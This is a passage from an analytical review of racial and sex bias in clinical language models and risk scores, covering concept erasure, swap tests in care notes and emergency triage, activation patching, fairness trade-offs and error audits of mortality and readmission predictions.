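After gradient reversal on the last-token vector, a linear probe identified race correctly from that vector 20.3% of the time and a small neural network 20.6%, so race had become almost unrecoverable from it. The linear probe was still right about 32% of the time when it used the average vector.

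Gradient reversal had little information to remove from the first vector. When the same model was trained without it, the linear probe's accuracy was only 23.0%. In a test set of 2,500 notes, gradient reversal reduced the probe's correct answers from about 75 more than chance to about 8 more. With the average vector, the probe still got about 300 more than chance.

The researchers also tried applying gradient reversal to the average vector, but even with their best version, the linear probe still scored 30.8% on the data they used to choose among versions. They suggest that averaging combines clues scattered across the text. That would fit the nursing notes, in which race remained predictable after the 50 most predictive words were removed.

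The success also faded with more training, as the linear probe's accuracy on the last-token vector rose back to 22.7% when training continued from 1,200 to 2,000 steps. Telling the original model to be neutral about demographics did not hide race either, and 46% of the summaries then contained words such as "race" or "racial identity".

Cleaning the vector barely changed how much the summaries revealed about race. A classifier identified race correctly from them 29.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for summaries from the original model and 29.8% for summaries written by clinicians. A hospital that cleaned the vector but shared the summaries would therefore still be sharing information about race.

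Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Only 4.3% of the MIMIC discharge summaries they used mentioned race, but one feature separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 63% in a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model and 72% in a larger one. This feature responded to "African American", but also to premature labor, gunshot wounds, cocaine use and incarceration.

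The feature could also change the models' answers. Ahsan and Wallace asked each model whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, then artificially strengthened the feature. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason, so a clinician could not have detected its influence by reading them.

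Switching the feature off reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46% in a simple task, where the smaller model was asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse. In more realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital record whether a patient was at risk of a particular condition, switching off seven to nine race-related features hardly changed the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the difference between Black and White patients in four of five tests.

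Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic tasks, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) also found racial information spread across a model's layers. If so, removing all of it would also remove medical information that the model may need. For example, a feature for premature labor carries some information about race.

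### Why hiding race does not make a score right

Even if erasure worked perfectly, its effect on a score would depend on why the score was related to race. In the simulation, Black and White patients needed the imaginary treatment equally often, so hiding race completely would have removed the bias. The developer of the 2019 care-management score left race out, but the score still ranked Black patients too low because it predicted health care costs instead of health needs.

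If the groups really differ in the target concept, removing race can make a correct score wrong. Suppose that 40% of group A and 60% of group B have an illness, and that in both groups a score averages 70 for people who are ill and 30 for people who are well. Linear erasure makes the two groups' average scores equal, in this example by raising every score in group A by 4 points and lowering every score in group B by 4.

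| Average score | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before erasure | 46 | 54 | +8 |
| People who are ill, before erasure | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Everyone, after erasure | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| People who are ill, after erasure | 74 | 66 | −8 |

After erasure the score gap is zero, but ill people in group B now score 8 points lower than equally ill people in group A. A hospital that used the score to decide who gets extra care would put group B at a disadvantage.

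He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a November 2026 paper on medical images, prove that the conflict is general. When an attribute is associated with the condition that a model is supposed to detect, linear erasure can make the average vectors equal across everyone or equal among people with the same diagnosis. It cannot do both unless it also destroys all the linear information about the diagnosis. If the score separates ill from well people equally in both groups, the new gap among people with the same diagnosis is

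−(difference in illness rates) × (difference in score between ill and well).

In the example, that is −0.20 × 40 = −8.

The paper uses the term "conditional leakage" for information about a hidden attribute that remains among people with the same diagnosis. To measure it, the researchers used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. The X-rays showed a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

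After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 50% on the data used for fitting. LEACE guarantees that result, so it doesn't measure how well the tube is hidden in new images. When the researchers tested new images and compared only patients with the same diagnosis, a more flexible model could still detect the tube with an AUC of 77%, down from 87% before erasure. The AUC of a linear model for the collapsed lung itself also fell, from 91% to 73%.

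The researchers then changed the method to equalize the averages only within each diagnosis. The AUC for the collapsed lung recovered to 87%, and the tube was no easier to detect than before. But flexible models could still detect the tube with either version. In the same tests on photographs of faces, the new version helped only for attributes that were strongly associated.

Nobody seems to have repeated the chest tube experiment with race and clinical notes. But the proof applies to any attribute with two values, so it covers a comparison of Black and White patients whenever an illness is more common in one group. It also shows that an auditor should check whether race is predictable among patients with the same condition, as well as across all patients.

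Another X-ray study, *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026), measured how erasure affects diagnostic errors. It used LEACE to remove age, sex and race from the vectors of two image models, then compared how often classifiers built on those vectors labeled sick patients healthy. The table shows how much more often this happened to one group than to its comparison group.

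| Group compared | Image model | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with the largest age group | BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| | RAD-DINO | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Black patients, compared with White patients | BiomedCLIP | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
| | RAD-DINO | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

Erasure reduced the age gap in both models. The racial gap barely changed in RAD-DINO, and the larger drop in BiomedCLIP could be due to chance because it comes from only three training runs. In BiomedCLIP, erasure also turned a small advantage for patients aged 80 and over into a small disadvantage.

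Part of the reason may be that the erasure was incomplete. In RAD-DINO, it lowered the AUC for predicting race from 80% to 54% with a linear probe, but only to 67% with a small neural network. The classifiers in the table were also small neural networks, so they could have used the remaining information about race.

Linear erasure could remove the average racial gap from the fatigue score too. Like adding race to that model's inputs, it would remove the gap whether it was an error or a real difference in care.

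## Changing a patient's sex in notes read by language models

Changing the sex stated in a note is easier than removing every trace of the patient's sex. In a swap test, researchers give a language model two versions of a text that differ only in words such as "Mrs" and "she", and compare the outputs. Any consistent difference must come from those words. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran such a test on English care records. One of the four models tested, Google's Gemma, described men's health problems more often and more directly than the same problems in women.

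### Two versions of the same care note

The texts came from a London council's records on 3,046 older adults, written between 2010 and 2020. Each was a social worker's "pen portrait" of one person's needs. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and dropped those that would make no sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling, then rewrote each portrait for the other sex. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, leaving 617. The people described were 82.5 years old on average, and 361 were women.

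Four models summarized both versions: small editions of Llama 3 and Gemma, released in 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, from 2019. Each model summarized each version six times with different length limits, for a total of 29,616 summaries.

Rickman first measured sentiment. One candidate tool scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently, so Rickman excluded it. The two remaining tools, Regard and SiEBERT, showed no such difference, but their scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09. Both scored Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, and with SiEBERT the share of positive sentences was about 4 percentage points higher for women. T5's summaries were slightly more positive about men, the two tools gave conflicting results for BART, and Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference.

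Rickman then counted words on four themes. The notes used these words equally often for both sexes, so the summaries should have too.

| Words in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
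| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

For men, Gemma used 5% more words about physical health, 8% more about mental health and 10% more about physical appearance. All three differences were significant. The only other significant difference was that BART used more subjective language for men.

The use of individual words differed more between men and women. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another, the man's summary listed delirium,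 a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

Rickman searched all of Gemma's summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes and found only 18 cases, 11 of them in summaries about women. The differences therefore came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's illnesses rather than inventing illnesses for men.

Rickman concludes that Gemma was biased against women, not men as sentiment alone might suggest, because councils allocate care by need and a positive summary can make a woman seem to need less. That is plausible, but the study did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

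The theme tests also treat every word as an independent observation. But one summary can repeat a word, and each note has six summaries, so the p-values may be too small. Gemma's output also varies from run to run. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Rickman found similar differences in about 400 synthetic notes. The result may not apply to later versions of Gemma. Google responded that the model was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*.

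### Emergency cases with 32 backgrounds

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested many more patient characteristics in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half the cases were real and half synthetic.

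The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. A summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also directed patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups.

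Some of these labels are medically relevant. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient whom she would otherwise send home to rest, so a change in the recommendation is not always bias. Medical relevance is a much weaker justification when recommendations for scans depend on the patient's income.

Another objection is that language models sometimes change their answers when nothing in the case has changed. Omar and colleagues repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reply that the overall share of each answer can stay the same while the answers to individual cases change. That is true, but it matters mainly for claims about individual cases. Random changes should affect all groups alike, so they cannot explain a sixfold difference between group averages.

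### How often a model disagrees with itself

Many swap tests report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the patient's sex or race does. A flip rate is hard to interpret unless we also know how often the model's answer changes when the same case is run again. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a clinical system built on a language model. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

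They also show that, for a yes-or-no decision,

expected flip rate = average self-disagreement + (difference in probability)².

Suppose a model recommends admission 30% of the time when a case describes a woman and 40% of the time when it describes a man. Two runs of the woman's version disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and two runs of the man's version disagree 48% of the time, for an average of 45%. One run of each version is expected to disagree 46% of the time, so the 10-point bias adds only 1 point to the flip rate. The bias is easier to detect by checking which version gets the recommendation more often.

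### Triage and pain in newer models

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five newer models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases. They built the cases from MIMIC records of vital signs, complaints and medications, not from clinical notes, and added invented first names. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Changing the patient's sex and name changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews interpret this as sensitivity to sex in all five models.

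Their own data suggest otherwise for three of the models. In one condition, they removed the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral. This should have made the two versions of each case identical, so the flip rate there roughly measures how often a model gives different answers to the same text.

| Model | Flip rate, sex and name changed | Flip rate, name, age and sex removed | Woman rated less urgent, minus man rated less urgent |
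|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | +4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | +0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 points |

The last column, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios, shows the direction of the changes. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it rated the man as less urgent, and this imbalance disappeared when the cases did not state the patient's sex. DeepSeek therefore responded to sex, even though its flip rate hardly changed. The small differences for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

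Young and Matthews say their results show substantially more bias than an earlier study found in over 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux. In that study, a language model rated patients as less urgent about 2.1% more often when the text described them as women. But Young and Matthews compare that percentage with ratios from their own results. If the Bordeaux figure is in percentage points, it falls between the figures for Gemini and DeepSeek in the last column.

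The imbalance was largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. It also varied with age. Gemini slightly favored women among patients aged 18 to 44, but among those over 65 it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. The study never changed a patient's age, so other differences between younger and older patients' cases could explain this pattern.

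A later study by the same researchers, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026), found almost no effect of race or sex on pain assessment. Seventeen models answered six pain cases prepared by the researchers, and 14 of those models also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case had versions for men and women of four races, and either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and neither women nor men consistently received higher ratings.

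The results for opioids are less certain, because a difference of more than 10 percentage points remains possible in a few comparisons. The six differences that were still statistically significant after a weaker correction, applied within each model, all favored Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more, as the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

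A finding of no difference can also depend on how researchers set up the task. In Young and Matthews's pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A copied number cannot reveal bias, so the researchers removed the ratings. They collected a one-sentence explanation with each answer but did not analyze the explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can appear in such explanations even when the answer stays the same.

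Earlier studies more often found differences. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports gender bias in 15 of 16 studies, though many of them tested older models on other tasks, such as writing recommendation letters. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication than men. The November 2026 study included newer versions of Qwen and found no such effect.

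In the 2026 results, the effect of stated sex depends on the model and the task. The results therefore do not support a general claim that language models undervalue women's symptoms, or that newer models have solved the problem. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these two studies were small, inexpensive ones, so larger models could behave differently.

### Changing sex inside the model

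Researchers can also change the model's internal representation of the patient without changing the text. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

They used a method called activation patching:

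1. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the numbers it computed for the word "Male" at each layer.
2. They asked the model to invent a patient with a given disease. While it processed the request, they replaced the numbers for part of the disease's name, at one layer, with the saved ones.
3. They repeated this for different words and layers, and measured how much each replacement raised the probability that the invented patient was male.

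The strongest effect came from a single middle layer, the 18th. When the researchers doubled the saved numbers before inserting them, every invented patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis became male, and the quality of the text hardly changed. Numbers saved from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect. They also changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries, so the model seems to use a representation of maleness that is not specific to medicine.

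Race was harder to change. Both early and middle layers affected it, and replacing the numbers at one layer had less effect than it did for sex. Replacing them at several neighboring layers at once worked better.

The researchers then used patching to test the effect of swapping a patient's sex or race on summaries of 1,000 real hospital stays by women with anxiety. They replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs" with "patient" and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "female" instead of "male", and 8.3 points more often when they patched in "Black" instead of "White". When they stated the patient's sex or race in words, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race.

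For sex, changing the written label and changing the model internally had closely matching effects. For race, the internal change had about twice the effect of the written label. Models may respond more cautiously when a prompt mentions race openly, but the researchers had also doubled the inserted numbers, which could exaggerate the effect. The race estimate also varied widely with the wording of the question, and the study tested only one model.

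A model may also hold information about sex outside the layer where researchers can most easily change it. Liu and colleagues trained a summarization model to hide demographic information, but a probe could still identify recorded sex from the model's average vector more than 99% of the time.

### What a swap leaves in place

A swap test measures the effect of the words that researchers change. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that it doesn't measure what would have happened if the patient had belonged to another group. A woman's note with the pronouns changed still contains her illnesses, her social circumstances and whatever her doctor chose to write about her as a woman.

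The score gap between women and men therefore has two parts:

score gap = (women's notes as written − women's notes changed to describe men) + (women's notes changed to describe men − men's notes as written),

where each term is an average score. The first bracket is the effect of the stated sex, which a swap test measures. The second is the effect of everything else that differs between the notes. The table applies this to two invented models.

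| Average score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women's notes as written | 58 | 50 |
| Women's notes changed to describe men | 58 | 54 |
| Men's notes as written | 50 | 50 |
| Effect of stated sex | 0 | −4 |
| Effect of the rest of the note | +8 | +4 |
| Score gap | +8 | 0 |

Model A passes the swap test but has a score gap of 8 points. Model B fails the test but has no score gap.

The physician fatigue score probably resembles Model A. Changing "she" to "he" would hardly alter a note's length, its share of certainty words or how predictable it is, so the score should stay almost the same. Yet the score was slightly lower for women than for men, and it fell with the patient's age.

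DeepSeek's triage ratings show that a model can also fail a swap test but pass a group comparison. DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women in the five-model study, but among patients with the same rating, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. On balance, the bias changed the ratings in only about 4 pairs in 100, too few to affect the admission rates much.

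Swap tests also cannot detect bias that is already in the notes. If a doctor describes a woman's pain as anxiety, both versions of the note contain that description, and a model that relies on it will treat the two patients equally. Researchers usually leave out cases that depend on sex. Rickman excluded notes about domestic violence, and Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy and prostate problems from their triage pairs, so these tests don't show how models handle such cases.

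Race is even harder to swap than sex. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps "black" and "white" when they describe people, but does not change names or indirect clues. The experiments with redacted nursing notes showed that the remaining words can still reveal a patient's race. A model that gives the same answer after such a swap may be ignoring race or inferring it from the rest of the note.

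## Errors by race and sex in models that predict death and readmission from notes

Hospitals eventually find out whether a patient died or was readmitted within 30 days, so researchers can count a model's errors on these outcomes for each racial group or sex, which they cannot do for fatigue or mistrust. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* describes one such model, NYUTron, which a health system trained on its clinical notes. NYUTron had an AUC of 78.7% to 94.9% on five tasks, including predicting death in the hospital and readmission within 30 days.

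Error counts can be compared between groups in several ways, so the counts alone don't show whether a model is fair. When an event is more common in one group than in another, the main standards of fairness conflict.

### Three standards in conflict

Suppose a model flags every patient whose predicted risk of death is above a cutoff. Equal selection rates mean that it flags the same share of patients in each group. Equal error rates mean that each group has the same false positive rate (the share of survivors flagged) and the same false negative rate (the share of deaths missed). Calibration within groups means that predicted risks match observed death rates in each group. Predictive parity, its counterpart for flagged patients, means that the same share of flagged patients die in each group.

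In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients. In group A 200 of them die, and in group B 100 do.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 240 | 120 | 200 | 150 |
| Deaths missed | 80 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Survivors flagged | 120 (15%) | 60 (6.7%) | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

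With Model 1, a flag means the same thing in both groups, but survivors in group A are more than twice as likely to get one. Model 2 has equal error rates, but a flag means a 60% risk in one group and a 40% risk in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links these figures:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate),

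where p is the group's event rate and v is the share of flagged patients who have the event. For Model 1, this gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 15% in group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7% in group B. If v and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They require calibration within groups. They also require that people who have the event get the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do not have it. Call these two averages s₁ and s₀. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its event rate, so

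0.2 s₁ + 0.8 s₀ = 0.2 in group A, and
0.1 s₁ + 0.9 s₀ = 0.1 in group B.

The only solution is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. If the event rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and an imperfect score could satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the event rates are nearly equal.

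Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to be rated high risk. The developer replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. Both claims were true. Chouldechova shows that the second made some imbalance in errors unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different overall rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

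Equal selection rates are a poor standard for models that predict death. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B die, even a perfect model would flag the two groups at different rates. Equal selection rates can also hide unequal errors. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes four models that predicted readmission for 112,077 patients after colorectal cancer surgery. Error rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model, but all four passed a selection-rate test comparing Black and White patients.

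The choice between the other standards should depend on what happens after a patient is flagged. A missed death is the worse mistake if a flag brings extra monitoring, but a false alarm could be worse if the flag prompts a conversation about stopping treatment.

### Death is a better label than readmission

Hospitals record deaths on their own wards almost without error, but a label based on these records still depends partly on where people die, because a patient who leaves for a hospice and dies there counts as a survivor.

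Readmission is much less clear-cut than death, and researchers define it in different ways. *ClinicRealm* (2024), a comparison of language models with older methods, counts a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. The label in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) includes both planned and unplanned returns, so a return for a scheduled operation counts the same as one for an emergency.

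Readmission is also harder to predict than death. In *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, the best model for death had an AUC of about 83% and the best model for readmission 64.5%. The study attributes much of the difference to factors missing from its data.

The bigger problem for comparisons between groups is that readmission is recorded only for patients who reach a hospital. Suppose that 20% of patients in each of two groups become ill enough to need readmission. In one group 90% of them return, and in the other only 70% do, perhaps because they lack transport or fear the bill. The recorded rates are then 18% and 14%. A model calibrated to these labels would give the second group lower scores, although its need is the same. Six in every 100 patients in that group needed care and did not get it, and an evaluation against these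 labels would count predictions of no readmission for them as correct.

The label gap can also be in the opposite direction. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of 1.7 million operations in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system, found higher readmission rates for Black patients than for White patients, particularly between 2016 and 2020. The higher rates could reflect more complications, less support at home or better access to a hospital bed, and the readmission label alone cannot distinguish these causes.

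### Early audits of intensive-care and psychiatric notes

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) tested whether a model that predicts death from notes makes more mistakes for some racial groups. It used MIMIC notes on 25,879 adults who spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. The model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words in notes from the first 48 hours, and it had an AUC of 81%.

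Its overall error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for patients recorded as "Other". Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates but similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%), so unequal death rates cannot explain much of the difference. If, in both groups, half of the flagged patients died and the model missed 40% of deaths, Chouldechova's equation implies that the false positive rates would differ by less than half a percentage point. Chance may have contributed, since there were only about 880 Hispanic patients, of whom about 90 died.

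The paper describes the model as well calibrated because its Brier scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.11 across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A useless model that gave everyone a 10% risk would score 0.09 in a group where 10% died, so these scores are weak evidence of good calibration.

The paper's main contribution is to divide a gap in errors between groups into three parts. If the model is too simple to fit one group, researchers need a more flexible model. If it was trained on too few patients from a group, they need more data. If the notes contain less information about the outcome in one group, they need to measure something new. When the researchers trained on larger samples of the notes, errors fell in every group and some of the gaps narrowed. Other gaps were concentrated in particular illnesses. Among cancer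 patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across racial groups, and the paper suggests collecting more data on these patients.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) extended the analysis to sex and insurance. They used the same intensive-care patients and added 4,214 notes on 3,202 psychiatric patients at a New England hospital, for whom they predicted readmission within 30 days. They trained logistic regressions on the 5,000 most common words and repeated the split between training and test data 50 times.

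| Comparison | Death in intensive care | Psychiatric readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Differences already found in 2018 | Highest error for Black patients, not significant |
| Sex | Higher error for women | Higher error for women, not significant |
| Insurance | Higher error for public insurance | Higher error for private insurance |

Differences in event rates could explain the reversal for insurance. Publicly insured patients died more often in intensive care, and privately insured patients returned more often to the psychiatric hospital. In both cases, the group with more events had more errors. The study measured error as the share of all predictions that were wrong, which tends to rise with the event rate when events are uncommon. Model 2 in the invented example misses the same share of deaths and flags the same share of survivors in both groups, but it is wrong for 16% of patients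 in group A and 13% in group B.

Chen and colleagues report the difference in event rates but suggest that the errors may instead arise because notes capture outcomes better for the group that uses a care setting more regularly. They identify this group as publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. These groups had the higher error rates, so the explanation contradicts their results.

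The higher error for women in intensive care is also hard to interpret without separate false positive and false negative rates. *Peeking into a black box* audited a model that predicts death from structured MIMIC data instead of notes. It found no important difference by sex, but worse predictions for Black patients than for White patients.

Chen and colleagues did not try to correct the differences in error, but they showed that the content of the notes differed between groups. In the psychiatric notes, language about anxiety and chronic pain was more typical of White patients, and language about psychosis was more typical of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. A model trained on words therefore receives different information about each group, whether the differences come from the patients' illnesses or from how clinicians diagnosed them.

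### Fifty-seven tasks in *Hurtful Words*

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues took SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on clinical notes from MIMIC. They then kept its weights fixed and trained small neural networks on the vectors it produced and each patient's age and severity scores.

Only one of the 57 tasks was to predict death. The other 56 were to detect diagnoses, such as pneumonia or heart failure, that the hospital's billing department had coded after the stay. Zhang and colleagues treated these codes as correct, while acknowledging that they may contain errors or bias. As with the chronic conditions in the cost study, an illness that doctors missed has no code, so a model that also missed it would be scored as correct.

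They compared recall (the share of true cases found), the share of patients flagged, and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged). Each cell below gives the number of tasks on which the group had the higher figure, out of all tasks with a statistically significant gap.

| Group | Higher recall | Flagged more often | Higher specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
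| Men, compared with women | 8 of 13 | 9 of 25 | 16 of 20 |
| White patients | 3 of 4 | 18 of 22 | 2 of 12 |
| Black patients | 1 of 5 | 13 of 18 | 2 of 11 |
| Hispanic patients | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Patients on Medicare | 28 of 33 | 47 of 51 | 3 of 48 |

The models flagged Hispanic patients less often, which led to more missed cases and fewer false alarms. They flagged Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, more often, with the opposite result. Using a single cutoff for all patients produces this pattern when one group has more disease than another, so much of it may reflect different event rates rather than a failure to interpret some patients' notes.

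That explanation fits Black patients less well, because the models flagged them more often on most tasks with a gap but found fewer of their true cases in four out of five. About 3 of 57 tests would be significant by chance. The method also compared each ethnic group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes chance findings more likely. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance survived a correction for multiple tests.

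They tried to reduce these gaps with adversarial training, which cut the number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women from 13 to 9. The number of tasks with a significant gap stayed at 25 for flagging and 20 for specificity. They also question the aim of adversarial training, because a model with no information about a patient's group would tend towards equal selection rates, which they consider a problematic goal in medicine.

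### Tests of word associations

*Hurtful Words* also introduced a fill-in-the-blank test for clinical models. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction" and measured the probability of male and female words in the gap. The score is

log(probability with the condition stated / probability with the condition hidden).

A positive score means that mentioning the condition makes the word more likely. The model's scores for male and female words differed significantly for two of eight topics before training on clinical notes and for seven afterward.

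For high blood pressure, the score was +0.44 for male words and −0.40 for female words. If these are natural logarithms, mentioning the condition made male words about 55% more likely and female words about 33% less likely. High blood pressure is roughly equally common in men and women, but 56% of the MIMIC patients with the condition in their notes were men, so the model may have learned the association from the notes. The proportion of men cannot explain the result for mental illness, which also favored male words although 52% of those patients were women.

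Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022) likewise found that some gender associations in two clinical models conflicted with the medical literature (*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*).

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (June 2026) used a similar test for race and sex together. The audited model is not the 2019 *ClinicalBERT* that predicts readmission from notes. The audited model was less likely, for example, to fill a gap with "requested" or "agreed" when the sentence described a Black man or woman instead of a White man. The audit concluded that most such associations contradicted the word rates in the MIMIC notes.

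The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The audit reports 32 significant associations but lists only 17. It gives two sets of rates for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and the other for White patients. The rates are supposed to be per 10,000 words, but they almost exactly match percentages of 890 White, 130 Black, 24 Hispanic and 21 Asian cases, so they may be shares of a small sample of notes.

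If so, some contradictions depend on a single note. "Agitated" would appear in 6 of 130 notes about Black patients (4.6%) and 39 of 890 about White patients (4.4%). The model was less likely to predict the word for Black patients, so this counts as a contradiction in the audit, but it would count as agreement if the word appeared in one fewer note about a Black patient. The same is true of "agreed", and these two words account for four of the nine contradictions listed for Black patients. "Refused" is a stronger case, since its rate was about twice as high for Black patients (15.4% against 7.8%), yet the model was less likely to predict it for Black women.

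Even a reliable association test does not measure errors in predicting death. A model might associate "agitated" with one group but not use that association when estimating risk, or it might pass the test and still miss more deaths in that group. To find out whether the associations are related to the errors, researchers would have to measure both in the same model.

### Recent language models

No published study seems to have counted, by race and sex, the errors a current large language model makes when predicting death or readmission from notes. The closest recent studies each lack part of that comparison.

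*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* tested a GPT model's predictions of death from notes on critically ill patients with kidney failure. The model correctly identified 93% of the patients who died but only 13% of those who survived. The researchers looked for demographic bias by comparing death rates by ethnicity and sex, but those rates describe the patients, not the model's errors. Comparing recall (the share of deaths identified) across groups would also be a poor test of bias here, because a model that flags almost everyone will find most deaths in every group.

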